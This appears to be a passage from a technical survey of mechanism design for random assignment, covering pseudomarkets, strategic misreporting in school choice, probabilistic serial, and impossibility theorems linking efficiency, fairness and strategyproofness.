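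When everyone reports honestly, the prices are 1.875 for a, 1.125 for b and 0 for c. A full budget buys a 53.3% chance of a or an 88.9% chance of b. Ann spends her budget on b, and Cleo spends hers on a. Ben values these two options equally, since 0.6 × 0.889 = 0.533, so the mechanism can give him whatever mixture of a and b the others leave.

Suppose Ben reports v as his value for b. The market clears only if he appears indifferent, so b must cost v times as much as a. All three agents spend their whole budgets, so the two prices add up to 3. The price of a is therefore 3/(1 + v), and the price of b is 3v/(1 + v). Subtracting what Ann and Cleo buy leaves Ben with a true expected utility of

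(3.2 − v − 0.6/v)/3

for any v between 0.5 and 0.9. This is highest when v is the square root of 0.6, or about 0.775.

| | Ben reports 0.6 | Ben reports 0.775 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a | 1.875 | 1.69 |
| Price of b | 1.125 | 1.31 |
| Ben's chances of a, b and c | 46.7%, 11.1%, 42.2% | 40.8%, 23.6%, 35.5% |
| Ann's utility | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ben's utility | 0.533 | 0.550 |
| Cleo's utility | 0.533 | 0.592 |

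Because the mechanism now buys for the tastes Ben reported instead of his real ones, he gets a lottery worth 0.550 to him, when the best he could have at the new prices is worth 0.592. He still gains about 0.017 by lying, because the price of a has fallen, while Ann loses 0.11.

### What changes in a large market

Hylland and Zeckhauser then enlarge the example to 81 people and 27 places of each kind, with values for b from 0.90 down to 0.10 in steps of 0.01. The prices stay the same, and the person who values b at 0.60 is now the one whose report affects them, but he can move the ratio of the two prices only between 0.59 and 0.61. If he reports a value outside that range, someone with a neighbouring value becomes the indifferent buyer, and the mechanism buys the misreporter a lottery that suits his false report. Hylland and Zeckhauser find that every lie makes him worse off.

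More generally, an agent can gain only by changing prices in her favour, and one report among many usually changes them very little. Azevedo and Budish (2019) formalised this kind of incentive property as *strategyproofness in the large*. If the other agents' reports are independent draws from one distribution in which every type can occur, then for any small ε > 0, an agent can gain at most ε on average by lying, once there are enough participants. Envy-freeness helps to explain why the gain is so small. In a large market, an agent who copies someone else's report gets almost the same lottery as that person, and in an envy-free assignment she does not prefer that lottery to her own. *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities* (He, Miralles and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar large-market result for school choice, in which the price of a place depends on the pupil's priority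 at the school.

The guarantee holds only when participants are numerous relative to the number of different objects, so a thousand people choosing among a thousand distinct flats may still be too small a market. It also limits what a liar gains but not what others lose, as Ann's loss of 0.11 illustrates.

The promise also depends on how the mechanism chooses among equilibria. Eraslan, Fox and He (2026), in *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Cardinal-Preference Mechanisms in School Choice*, prove that truthfulness can fail in arbitrarily large markets if the pseudomarket selects the equilibrium with the highest welfare. Agents still do not envy one another, but one agent's report can change which equilibrium is selected, and prices may then jump. Eraslan and colleagues also show that truthfulness in the large holds if the mechanism instead maximises welfare over all envy-free assignments,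 for a class of welfare functions that give more weight to the worse off. This second mechanism may be more useful in practice, since the pseudomarket barely improved on probabilistic serial in their Seattle data.

Exact equilibrium prices are also hard to compute. Hylland and Zeckhauser expected trial and error to work, but *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Liu, Tao and Yan, 2026) proves that computing an exact equilibrium is as hard as finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game. The paper also gives a fast algorithm for approximate equilibria. With utilities between 0 and 1, it guarantees that nobody's lottery is more than about 0.076 worse than the best one her budget could buy, but it lets agents overspend by up to about 7.6%. That worst-case utility loss is more than four times what Ben gained by lying, and an organiser who relies on this guarantee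 accepts it in addition to losing exact truthfulness.

### Signalling through a manipulable ranking

An organiser can learn something about intensities without asking for utilities. Under the *Boston mechanism*, which Boston's public schools used until 2005, each school first admits pupils who list it first. If there are too many, it chooses among them by priority and then by lottery. It offers any remaining places to those who list it second, and so on. Listing a popular school first is risky, because a pupil who fails to get in may find her second choice already full.

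Suppose that a, b and c in the opening example are schools with one place each and no priorities. Ann lists b first and gets it, because Ben and Cleo both list a first. She gets 0.8, compared with 0.6 if she also listed a first. Ben and Cleo each have an even chance of a, worth 0.5, and either of them would get only 0.1 by competing with Ann for b. The mechanism collects only rankings, but it reaches the better assignment because Ann misreports hers.

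Boston replaced this mechanism with *deferred acceptance*. Pupils apply to schools in the order of their lists. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. Places become final only when there are no new rejections. Listing a popular school first therefore doesn't hurt a pupil's chances at other schools if it rejects them, and pupils do best by listing schools honestly. In the example, however, the mechanism gives everyone equal chances.

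Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2009), in *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice*, prove a general version of this comparison. They assume that all pupils rank the schools the same way, that schools have no priorities, and that each pupil knows only her own utilities. In any equilibrium of the Boston mechanism in which pupils with the same utilities behave alike, every pupil does at least as well as under deferred acceptance. The proof uses the fact that any pupil can draw her list at random from the distribution of lists that pupils submit in equilibrium. On average, this gets her an equal share of the places at every school, which is what deferred acceptance would give her. Her equilibrium list must be at least as good for her.

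Some parents in Boston made the same point less formally. At a public hearing in 2004, one objected to losing "the little power that parents have to prioritize".

Critics reply that this power belongs to families who know how to use it. In their empirical case against Boston's old mechanism, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) found that some parents paid close attention to each school's capacity, while others apparently did not. As many as 20% of applicants listed two oversubscribed schools as their first and second choices and had no chance at the second, because it had filled up with pupils who listed it first. Pathak and Sönmez (2008) showed that sophisticated families in effect gain priority over honest ones at every school except the honest family's first choice.

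Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda answer that Pathak and Sönmez assume strict priorities and sophisticated families who know everyone's preferences. If a lottery breaks ties and families know less, sophisticated pupils sometimes avoid popular schools, which leaves more room there for honest pupils. Doubling the opening example, so that there are two pupils of each type and two places at each school, shows that honest pupils can gain or lose. One pupil of each type is sophisticated and the other always reports honestly. Only the sophisticated Ann gains by lying, which gets her a place at b for certain. Everyone else gets a, b and c with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The honest Ben and Cleo each get an expected utility of 0.44, up from 0.4 under deferred acceptance, while the honest Ann gets 0.56, down from 0.6.

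The reply therefore answers only part of the criticism. Honest pupils can gain as a group, but the one who loses has exactly the preferences the mechanism is meant to reward. Priorities can also create losers. In another example from Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, four of six pupils do better than under deferred acceptance, one does equally well and one does worse. Eraslan and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Troyan that the Boston mechanism beats every strategyproof mechanism whatever the priorities are, but this comparison is ex ante, so a pupil may still do worse once she knows her priorities.

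According to Eraslan and colleagues, studies of Cambridge and Barcelona estimate that families do better on average under the Boston mechanism, but in Amsterdam strategic mistakes reverse the result. The case for signalling therefore depends on how well families strategise, which an organiser may not know in advance. Families do not need this skill in a pseudomarket, because they report their intensities directly and the mechanism does the calculations.

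### When truth need only be best on average

Bayesian incentive compatibility requires truth-telling to be best only on average over the others' utilities. It leaves somewhat more room for cardinal mechanisms than strategyproofness does, but not enough for full efficiency in voting. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, prove that a voting rule based on utilities is ex-ante efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible if and only if it is a dictatorship.

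Their notion of efficiency is stricter than the one used so far, because it also averages over the utilities that voters might have. A rule is then efficient only if it always elects the alternative with the highest weighted sum of utilities, using the same weights at every profile. Such rules reward exaggeration, as in the earlier example where Ann secured office a by understating the value of b.

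A voter never loses by raising the reported value of her best alternative to 1 and lowering that of her worst to 0. Unless one voter has all the weight, at least one voter has a positive weight of at most one half. Exaggerating in this way sometimes changes the result for that voter, so she gains on average. Unlike the similar result by Ehlers and colleagues, the theorem allows any correlation between voters, as long as the joint distribution of utilities has a density and every combination of utilities is possible.

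This last assumption fails in allocation, where agents care only about their own object, but the argument still helps to explain how the pseudomarket works. Hylland and Zeckhauser note that its assignments also maximise a weighted sum of utilities, with weights that depend on the reports. They add that agents would have strong incentives to lie if an organiser announced fixed weights.

Intensities can be useful even in voting, and even when full efficiency is out of reach. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a 2017 result by Kim that some Bayesian incentive compatible rules use intensities to achieve higher total utility than any ordinal rule. Miralles (2012), in *Cardinal Bayesian allocation mechanisms without transfers*, found the best Bayesian incentive compatible rule for allocating two objects among agents whose utilities are independent draws from one distribution. Agents trade chances of one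 object for chances of the other. In the opening example, if c means getting nothing, Ann would give up her 1/3 chance of a to raise her chance of b from 1/3 to 1. Miralles describes the full rule as a combination of lotteries, auctions and insurance.

Even Miralles's rule is not efficient in Kikuchi and Koriyama's sense. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* that when all agents prefer the same object, the rule draws lots to get them to reveal their intensities. With fixed weights, drawing lots between two assignments is efficient only if their weighted total utilities are equal, which almost never happens when utilities vary continuously. Without incentive constraints, all agents could therefore do better on average. But no Bayesian incentive compatible rule achieves a higher total than Miralles's, so this inefficiency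 comes from having to elicit intensities.

No such rule can identify an applicant who values every flat twice as much as another does, because the scale of people's utilities does not affect their choices. *Targeting Without Transfers* (Tokarski, 2026) studies what this means for an organiser who wants to give more to people in greater need. In a large market for two types of flat, equal budgets still maximise total utility if people with higher values for their favourite type tend to be choosier.

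When the neediest applicants are the least choosy, the organiser can sometimes do better by offering three options: a small chance of one type of good, an equally small chance of the other, or a larger total chance of getting either, split evenly between the two. The less choosy applicants take the split option, so more of the supply goes to those in need. The result is inefficient, because two people who chose the split option but prefer different types would both gain by trading their chances.

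## Lotteries over single objects: the impossibility theorems compared

When each agent gets one object by lottery, every mechanism described so far lacks efficiency, fairness or truthfulness. The pseudomarket is efficient and fair but manipulable, random priority is truthful and fair but can be inefficient, and serial dictatorship treats equals unequally. Zhou proved that some such failure is unavoidable when agents report utilities, and Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved the same for rankings. Neither theorem follows from the other, because their proofs rely on different conflicts.

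### Eating at equal speed

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed the *probabilistic serial* mechanism as an alternative to random priority. It treats each object as a cake of size 1. At time 0, every agent starts eating her favourite cake at a speed of one cake per unit of time. When a cake runs out, the agents who were eating it move on to their favourite remaining cake. At time 1, every agent has eaten one cake's worth in total, and the share of each cake she has eaten is her probability of getting that object.

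In the example from the earlier comparison of efficiency conditions, Ann and Ben rank the objects a, b, c, d, and Cleo and Dan rank them b, a, d, c. Ann and Ben eat a while Cleo and Dan eat b, and both objects run out at time 1/2. Ann and Ben then eat c, and Cleo and Dan eat d. The table compares the result with random priority.

| Ann's chance of getting | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random priority | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
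| Probabilistic serial | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Ann's chance of a rises from 5/12 to 1/2, her chance of a or b stays at 1/2, and her chance of avoiding d rises from 11/12 to 1. Ben gains equally, and so do Cleo and Dan under their own rankings. If each agent values the four objects, from best to worst, at 3, 2, 1 and 0, everyone's expected utility rises from about 1.83 to 2.

Under random priority, Ann gets b when Ben picks first and she picks second, and Cleo gets a when Dan picks first and she picks second. Before the draw, Ann and Cleo would both prefer to trade Ann's chance of b for Cleo's chance of a, so the lottery is inefficient. Each outcome is still efficient, because Ann never holds b in a draw where Cleo holds a.

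Eating rules out such exchanges. An agent starts on an object only after everything she likes better has run out. If Ann had some chance of b and preferred a, then a ran out before she started on b. If Cleo had some chance of a and preferred b, then b ran out before she started on a. These cannot both be true, because each object would have to run out before the other. The same reasoning rules out longer cycles of trades, so the assignment is SD-efficient. Conversely, every SD-efficient assignment results from eating at some speeds, which may differ between agents and change over time.

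Equal speeds also make the mechanism SD-envy-free. An agent eats only from her k best objects until all k have run out, and nobody else can eat more of them in that time, so she is at least as likely as anyone else to get one of them. *On Probabilistic Assignment Rules* (2025) recounts a result by Bogomolnaia and Heo (2012) that, for strict rankings, this is the only mechanism that satisfies SD-efficiency, SD-envy-freeness and bounded invariance.

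The mechanism is only weakly SD-strategyproof. An agent whose favourite is in little demand may do better by starting on a contested second choice, as Ann did earlier when she listed b above a.

### The conflict when agents report rankings

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem assumes strict rankings and equal numbers of agents and objects. With four or more agents, no mechanism is SD-efficient, is SD-strategyproof, and gives agents with the same ranking the same lottery. All three conditions are needed, since serial dictatorship, random priority and probabilistic serial each violate a different one and satisfy the other two.

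Mennle and Seuken prove their stronger version using only part of truthfulness, namely that an agent who swaps two neighbouring objects on her list does not change her chances of getting any other object. Suppose Ann and Ben always rank the objects in the order a, b, c, d, while Cleo and Dan change their lists. The table shows what the conditions then imply for Cleo and Dan.

| Row | Cleo's list | Cleo's chances of a, b, c, d | Dan's list | Dan's chances of a, b, c, d |
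|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | 1/4 each | a, b, c, d | 1/4 each |
| 2 | a, b, c, d | 1/4, 1/4, 1/3, 1/6 | a, b, d, c | 1/4, 1/4, 0, 1/2 |
| 3 | a, b, c, d | 1/4, 1/3, 1/3, 1/12 | a, d, b, c | 1/4, 0, 0, 3/4 |
| 4 | a, b, d, c | 1/4, 1/4, 0, 1/2 | a, b, d, c | 1/4, 1/4, 0, 1/2 |
| 5 | a, b, d, c | 1/4, 1/3, 1/6, 1/4 | a, d, b, c | 1/4, 0, 0, 3/4 |
| 6 | b, a, c, d | 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | a, b, c, d | 1/3, 1/6, 1/4, 1/4 |
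| 7 | b, a, c, d | 0, 7/12, 1/3, 1/12 | a, d, b, c | 1/3, 0, 0, 2/3 |
| 8 | b, a, d, c | 0, 7/12, at most 1/12, the rest | a, d, b, c | 1/3, 0, the rest of c, the rest of d |

Row 1 follows from equal treatment. In row 2 Dan swaps c and d, so he keeps his 1/4 chances of a and b. If he had any chance of c, somebody else would have some chance of d, and both would gain by trading. He therefore gets d with probability 1/2, and the other three split what remains equally. In row 3 he moves d above b. His chances of a and c stay the same, and by the same trading argument he has no chance of b.

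In row 5, Cleo has swapped c and d relative to row 3 and keeps her 1/4 chance of a and 1/3 chance of b. Relative to row 4, Dan has moved d above b and still has no chance of c, so he gets d with probability 3/4. By efficiency, Cleo gets the remaining 1/4 of d, which leaves her a 1/6 chance of c.

Rows 6 to 8 lead to almost the same lists as row 5 through a different sequence of changes. From row 7 to row 8, Cleo swaps c and d, so her chances of a and b stay at 0 and 7/12. Ann and Ben each get a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 5/24, and efficiency rules out giving them d. So each gets c with probability 11/24, which leaves 1/12 of c for Cleo and Dan together. But rows 5 and 8 differ only in that Cleo has swapped a and b, so her chance of c should be the same in both. It is 1/6 in row 5 and at most 1/12 in row 8, so no mechanism satisfies all the conditions.

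With more than four agents, we add a new object for each additional agent, which she likes best and the original four like least. Efficiency assigns it to her, and the rest of the argument is the same. A theorem by Chun and Yun (2020), which *On Probabilistic Assignment Rules* also reports, weakens truthfulness in much the same way. Their condition is that an agent's total chance of getting one of her k best objects does not change when she reorders her list without changing which objects those are.

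### The conflict when agents report utilities

Zhou (1990), in *On a Conjecture by Gale about One-Sided Matching Problems*, proved a conjecture that David Gale made in 1987. In Zhou's model there are again as many objects as agents. Agents report utilities scaled to run from 0 to 1, and ties are possible. With three or more agents, no strategyproof and ex-ante efficient mechanism always gives agents with the same utilities the same expected utility. This result is stronger than Gale's conjecture, which required such agents to get the same lottery. With two agents, random priority satisfies all the conditions, because the agents either want different objects and get them, or want the same one and have nothing to trade.

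Anno gives a short proof, which we can illustrate with three colleagues and three offices. A colleague is *single-minded* if she values office a at 1 and the other two at 0. If all three are single-minded, fairness requires that each have a 1/3 chance of getting a.

Now suppose Ann starts to value b a little, while nobody else does. Efficiency gives her b whenever she does not get a. Her chance of a must stay at 1/3, because if it rose, a single-minded Ann would pretend to value b, and if it fell, an Ann who values b only slightly would hide that she does. The same holds for Cleo if she starts to value c. So when Ann values b, Cleo values c and Ben is single-minded, Ann gets a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3, while Cleo gets a with probability 1/3 and c with probability 2/3. This leaves Ben a 1/3 chance of each office. If Ben values b instead and Ann is single-minded, he and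 Ann swap lotteries.

In the last step both value b, Ann at 0.4 and Ben at 0.5. Either could claim to be single-minded and get equal chances of all three offices. Neither can have more than a 1/3 chance of a, because a single-minded person would then imitate them. Ann must therefore get b with probability at least 1/3 to do as well as she would with equal chances.

By efficiency, Cleo has no chance of b, since she would trade it for c. Ben has no chance of c, since he values b more than Ann does and would trade a mixture of a and c for some of her chance of b. He must have some chance of a to offer, because without it he would have at most a 2/3 chance of b, worth about 0.33, which is less than the 0.5 he gets from equal chances. Ben's chances of a and b then add up to 1, and so do Ann's and Ben's chances of b, so Ben's chance of a equals Ann's chance of b. Ben's chance of a is at most 1/3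 and Ann's chance of b is at least 1/3, so both are exactly 1/3. Ben's chances of a, b and c are therefore 1/3, 2/3 and 0, and Ann has a 1/3 chance of each.

The person who reports the higher value for b thus gets an extra 1/3 chance of it without giving up any chance of a. If Ann reports 0.6 instead of 0.4, her expected utility rises from about 0.47 to 0.6, so the mechanism is not strategyproof.

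This proof uses fairness only for single-minded agents, so Anno's theorem also covers mechanisms that leave everyone at least as well off as equal chances would, even if they violate Zhou's fairness condition.

### Why neither theorem implies the other

Zhou's impossibility result does not depend on the ties that single-minded agents have. According to Anno, it holds for three agents even if they all have the same strict ranking. We can extend it to more agents by giving each additional agent a new object, as before.

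In a strict version of the profile in the last proof, Ann and Ben rank the offices a, b, c, and Cleo ranks them a, c, b. Random priority and probabilistic serial both give Ann and Ben chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and give Cleo a 1/3 chance of a and a 2/3 chance of c. This assignment is SD-efficient, because Ann and Ben agree on every comparison and neither can make a mutually beneficial trade with Cleo. It is not ex-ante efficient if Ben values b more than Ann does. Zhou's conflict is about which people with the same ranking should get more of the second-best office. SD-efficiency does not require a mechanism to distinguish between these people, and an ordinal mechanism has no information with which to do so.

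The conflict in Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem arises between agents whose rankings differ. SD-efficiency requires particular trades between them, and when an agent changes her reported ranking, these trades change her chances of getting objects she did not move. With three agents, random priority avoids this conflict, but Zhou's theorem already applies.

Both theorems apply with four or more agents, but the conversions between cardinal and ordinal mechanisms described earlier do not let us derive either theorem from the other. In particular, an ordinal theorem that implied Zhou's would have to assume no more than weak SD-strategyproofness, and for strict rankings, probabilistic serial is a counterexample to any such theorem.

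### When everyone has the same ranking

If all agents are known to share one ranking, giving them equal chances satisfies every ordinal condition, but strategyproofness, ex-ante efficiency and envy-freeness still conflict for cardinal mechanisms. Anno, who proved this conflict, has practical cases such as priority lists in mind. Everyone prefers a higher place on the list, but people differ in how much each place matters to them. Anno's theorem also covers divisible goods, such as cash and food stamps from a local government. All recipients prefer cash to food stamps of the same face value, but some mind less than others that food stamps can only buy food.

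A common ranking does not prevent price manipulation in a pseudomarket either, since the three people in Hylland and Zeckhauser's example also shared one.

Anno could not settle whether Zhou's weaker fairness condition conflicts with strategyproofness and efficiency on this domain when there are more than three agents. The usual method of adding agents who want only new objects does not work here, because everyone must rank the new objects the same way. Anno does show that no strategyproof and efficient mechanism can both satisfy this condition and guarantee every agent some fixed positive level of utility.

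Bogomolnaia and Moulin's *A simple random assignment problem with a unique solution* studies a slightly richer ordinal model, in which all agents rank the objects in the same way but each knows privately which of them are worse for her than receiving nothing. Probabilistic serial is fully SD-strategyproof in this model. Everyone who is still eating eats the same object, so an agent's report determines only when she stops. Stopping too early loses her chances of objects she wants, and stopping too late gives her chances of objects she does not want. Probabilistic serial is also the only mechanism in this model that is SD-efficient and SD-strategyproof and treats equals equally. But the model includes the case in which everybody accepts every object, so with three agents and three objects Zhou's impossibility still holds, and no mechanism that collects utilities satisfies the cardinal conditions.

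### Rankings with ties

Probabilistic serial requires strict rankings because it does not specify which object an agent with two favourites should eat first. *A solution to the random assignment problem on the full preference domain* (Katta and Sethuraman, 2006) extends it to ties. At each stage, the extended mechanism uses maximum-flow methods to find the group of agents whose favourite objects are scarcest per head, and divides those objects among them. It is still SD-efficient and envy-free, but it is no longer even weakly SD-strategyproof.

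Suppose Ann ranks the offices a, b, c and Ben ranks them a, c, b, while Cleo likes a and b equally and c least. Ann and Ben share a equally because it is the only favourite of each. Cleo eats b, first alone and then with Ann, and gets it with probability 3/4. If she instead reports the ranking a, b, c, she eats a with the others before turning to b, and gets a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 1/2. Her chance of getting one of her two favourites rises from 3/4 to 5/6, so she is better off under every utility function that fits her true ranking.

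Aziz, Luo and Rizkallah (2017) proved in *Incompatibility of efficiency and strategyproofness in the random assignment setting with indifferences* that, with three or more agents, no mechanism that coincides with probabilistic serial on strict rankings is both ex-post efficient and weakly SD-strategyproof when ties are possible. The proof uses the same three colleagues and changes only Cleo's preferences.

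1. If Cleo ranks a, b, c, probabilistic serial gives her a or b with probability 5/6.
2. If she likes a and b equally, efficiency gives her no chance of a, because whichever of the others received b would want to swap with her. For her not to gain by reporting a, b, c, her chance of b must be at least 5/6.
3. If she ranks b, c, a, probabilistic serial gives her b with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4. By claiming to like a and b equally, she could raise her chance of b to at least 5/6 and still have no chance of a, so she would lie.

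The theorem's only fairness condition is what it inherits from probabilistic serial. Katta and Sethuraman had already shown that no mechanism for rankings with ties is SD-efficient, envy-free and weakly SD-strategyproof. Aziz and colleagues left open whether envy-freeness could be replaced in this result by *anonymity*, which requires that swapping two agents' reports swaps their lotteries.

Suppose that no anonymous ordinal mechanism is SD-efficient and weakly SD-strategyproof when ties are possible. Choosing one utility function for each ranking would then show that no anonymous cardinal mechanism is ex-ante efficient and strategyproof. This would derive most of Zhou's theorem from an ordinal result, though with a stronger fairness assumption than Zhou's.

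### A theorem found by computer

Brandl and colleagues settled the corresponding question for voting with ties in the theorem mentioned earlier. Symmetry, SD-efficiency and weak SD-strategyproofness are incompatible when there are at least four voters and at least four alternatives.

One of their examples shows that ties can make random serial dictatorship, in which voters take turns in random order to narrow down the set of winners, inefficient. Suppose the first voter likes a and c equally and prefers both to b and d, and the second voter has the opposite preferences. The third voter likes a and d best, then b, then c. The fourth likes b and c best, then a, then d. The rule elects a and b with probability 7/24 each, and c and d with probability 5/24 each. A coin toss between a and b would be just as good for the first two voters and better for the other two, who would still get a favourite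 with probability 1/2 but never their last choice.

To prove the theorem, Brandl and colleagues first reduced it to the case of four voters and four alternatives. A rule for more voters and alternatives can be turned into a rule for four of each by making the extra voters indifferent between all alternatives and having the other voters rank the extra alternatives last. They then treated the winning probabilities at each profile as unknowns and wrote the conditions as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". An SMT solver, a program that checks whether such conditions can all hold at once, found that they could not.

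With only the solver's answer, readers would have had to trust the program that generated the list of constraints. Brandl and colleagues therefore extracted a small part of the list, 94 constraints on 47 profiles, that is contradictory on its own. They translated it into a formal proof, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked every step. They also wrote a version for human readers, which they call tedious to check.

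The theorem leaves the question about assignment open, because assignment corresponds to a smaller domain of voting preferences, where the conditions might be compatible.

### Stronger fairness and weaker efficiency

Equal treatment of equals restricts a mechanism only when two agents submit identical lists, which may be rare. *Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment* (Nesterov 2014) examines which other properties a strategyproof mechanism can have when agents report strict rankings. The table shows which combinations are possible with four or more agents. Strategyproofness means SD-strategyproofness throughout.

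| Fairness condition | With ex-post efficiency | With SD-efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of equals | Random priority | Impossible |
| Everyone's lottery dominates equal chances | Random priority | Impossible |
| Weak SD-envy-freeness | Random priority | Impossible |
| SD-envy-freeness | Impossible | Impossible |

The second row means in practice that, if everyone is entitled to an equal chance of each object, no strategyproof mechanism can start from these entitlements and always reach an SD-efficient assignment that everyone prefers. Some organisers ignore preferences altogether. Nesterov mentions the Japanese schools abroad, whose teachers each go to one of more than 80 schools regardless of their wishes.

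The last row is the most surprising because the only efficiency it requires is ex-post. It also holds with three agents. Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that random priority is the only mechanism for three agents that is strategyproof and ex-post efficient and treats equals equally. SD-envy-freeness implies equal treatment when rankings are strict, so random priority is the only mechanism that could meet the row's requirements. It fails SD-envy-freeness in the first example of the three colleagues, where Ann ranked the offices a, b, c and had a 2/3 chance of a or b, while Cleo, who put b first, had a 5/6 chance of b. If Ann values b almost as much as a, she envies Cleo.

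*Strategy-proof and envy-free random assignment* shows what is possible if we also give up ex-post efficiency. Its mechanism lets one randomly drawn agent take her favourite object and distributes the rest among the others with equal chances. With three agents, this is the only strategyproof and envy-free mechanism that meets two weak efficiency conditions. In the example, Cleo's chance of b falls from 5/6 to 2/3, so Ann no longer envies her. The lost 1/6 goes to Ben, who likes b least and would trade it to Cleo for c.

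These results are all ordinal, but collecting utilities does not by itself make the impossible cases that require SD-efficiency possible. A cardinal mechanism may distinguish between agents with the same ranking, so it need not satisfy equal treatment in the ordinal sense. But a designer who collects utilities to improve efficiency will usually want ex-ante efficiency, and then Zhou's and Anno's theorems apply.

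### Whether random priority is the only choice

Since SD-efficiency is unattainable, random priority looks like the natural compromise, because it is strategyproof and ex-post efficient and treats equals equally. For many years it was unknown whether any other mechanism for strict rankings had all three properties. In 2025 Basteck and Ehlers showed that others exist whenever there are at least five agents and five objects. *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness* (Ben Zaquen and Holzman, 2026) settles the remaining cases, letting the numbers of agents and objects differ and assuming that everyone prefers any object to none. Under that assumption, random priority is the only such mechanism if and only if there are at most three agents, or exactly four agents and four objects.

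With four agents and two objects, a and b, an alternative to random priority is easy to find. When two agents prefer a and the other two prefer b, random priority sometimes gives both objects to agents with the same favourite, so one of them gets her second choice. The alternative mechanism instead assigns a by a coin toss between the two agents who prefer a, and b by a separate coin toss between the two who prefer b. At all other profiles, it follows random priority.

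Each agent still gets an object with probability 1/2 whatever she reports, so a lie can only change which object she gets. At the evenly split profile, a truthful agent gets her favourite with probability 1/2 and never gets the other object, so no lie can help her. An agent who creates this profile by lying can get only the object she likes less. The mechanism is therefore SD-strategyproof, and at the evenly split profile everyone does better than under random priority, which gives each agent her favourite with probability 5/12.

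Alternatives to random priority are harder to build for larger markets. Ben Zaquen and Holzman describe random priority as an average over all ways of assigning agents to the roles in a deterministic mechanism. They change that mechanism at a few carefully chosen profiles, keeping it truthful and efficient, and then take the average again. They also show that adding bounded invariance, non-bossiness and a further monotonicity condition does not make random priority unique in sufficiently large markets. Its wide use therefore can't be defended by claiming that these axioms rule out every other mechanism, and its simplicity may be the best defence.

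### How much a truthful mechanism must waste

In practice, agents would often rather receive nothing than some of the objects, for example when they would rather pay for a private school than accept certain public ones. A mechanism can then waste objects. Martini (2016) proved that every strategyproof mechanism for strict rankings that treats equals equally is wasteful, meaning that an agent sometimes has some chance of receiving one object although she prefers another that has some chance of going unassigned.

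Basteck and Ehlers (2026), in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment*, measure how large the waste must be. In one of their examples, Ann accepts a and then c, Ben accepts b and then c, and Cleo and Dan both accept b and then a. Under random priority, c stays unassigned in the four of 24 orders where Ann and Ben are the first two to pick, because they take a and b and the others do not want c. Ann gets nothing in another four orders, where she picks last and Ben is not first, because Ben takes c and the others take a and b. So Ann and c, which she would accept, each go unassigned with probability 1/6, though never in the same draw. Probabilistic serial would assign all of c, but it is not SD-strategyproof.

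Basteck and Ehlers prove that no mechanism that is strategyproof, is ex-post efficient and treats equals equally can guarantee waste of this kind below 1/6. Random priority, the standard mechanism, achieves this bound when there are four agents or three objects. If we instead count how much of an object could go to all the unassigned agents who want it, the bound is 1/4, and random priority achieves it with three objects. Both bounds concern the worst profile and count only unassigned objects, so they don't measure the utility lost when every object is assigned but some go to the wrong agents.

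All these results hold for a fixed number of distinct objects. The conflict between SD-efficiency and truthfulness weakens when each object has many copies, like places at a school. Nesterov cites a result by Che and Kojima (2010) that random priority becomes approximately SD-efficient as the number of copies grows. The additional copies are essential, because with only one of each object, the share of profiles at which random priority is SD-efficient shrinks to zero as the problem grows.

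Under probabilistic serial, additional copies of the objects improve agents' incentives to report truthfully. *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* (2026) describes a theorem by Kojima and Manea (2010) for a fixed list of object types. For any given utility function, if there are enough copies of every type, an agent with that utility function does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report. This guarantee is exact, whereas strategyproofness in the large allows a small gain from lying and averages over the other agents' reports. But the number of copies needed depends on the utility function, so an organiser with a given number of school places can make this guarantee only to pupils who are not too close to indifference between two schools.

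## Several objects per person: additive, lexicographic and unrestricted preferences

When a deterministic mechanism assigns bundles, utilities matter only through the ranking of bundles they produce. Suppose Ann has additive values over three goods and ranks them a, b, c. Whether her values are 9, 4 and 3 or 90, 5 and 1, she ranks all eight bundles in the same order, so by the imitation argument a truthful mechanism must give her the same bundle. It may give her a different one if her values are 5, 4 and 3, because she then prefers {b, c} to {a}. Given her ranking of the three goods, her values can affect her own bundle only through whether a is worth more to her than b and c together.

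Assuming additive utilities therefore restricts which rankings of bundles an agent may have. With three goods, there are 48 strict rankings of bundles in which an extra good always helps. Additive utilities produce 12 of these, and lexicographic preferences produce 6. The 12 additive rankings are also the responsive ones. With four goods, additivity is stricter than responsiveness. A responsive agent may prefer {a} to {b, c} and also prefer {b, c, d} to {a, d}, but no additive utility fits both preferences, because adding d raises the utility of {a} and {b, c} by the same amount.

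The choice between these classes could affect which mechanisms are truthful.

### Characterizations that assume efficiency

In a serial-quota mechanism, agents take turns and each picks a fixed number of goods. Babaioff and Manaker Morag credit these mechanisms to Pápai (2000). Pápai first considered agents with strict preferences who prefer any bundle with more goods to any bundle with fewer. For such agents, the serial-quota mechanisms that hand out every good are the only ones that are truthful, non-bossy, neutral and Pareto efficient.

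Fewer quotas are efficient if an agent may prefer one excellent good to two mediocre ones. Suppose the first agent picks one of three goods and the second gets the other two. If the first values the goods at 11, 10 and 10 and the second values them at 10, 1 and 1, both want to swap bundles. Pápai showed that when agents may have any strict preferences in which more goods are better, only the first agent can have a quota above one. No such swap then exists, because the first agent already holds her favourite bundle of its size. She could gain only by getting more goods, which would leave some later agent with none.

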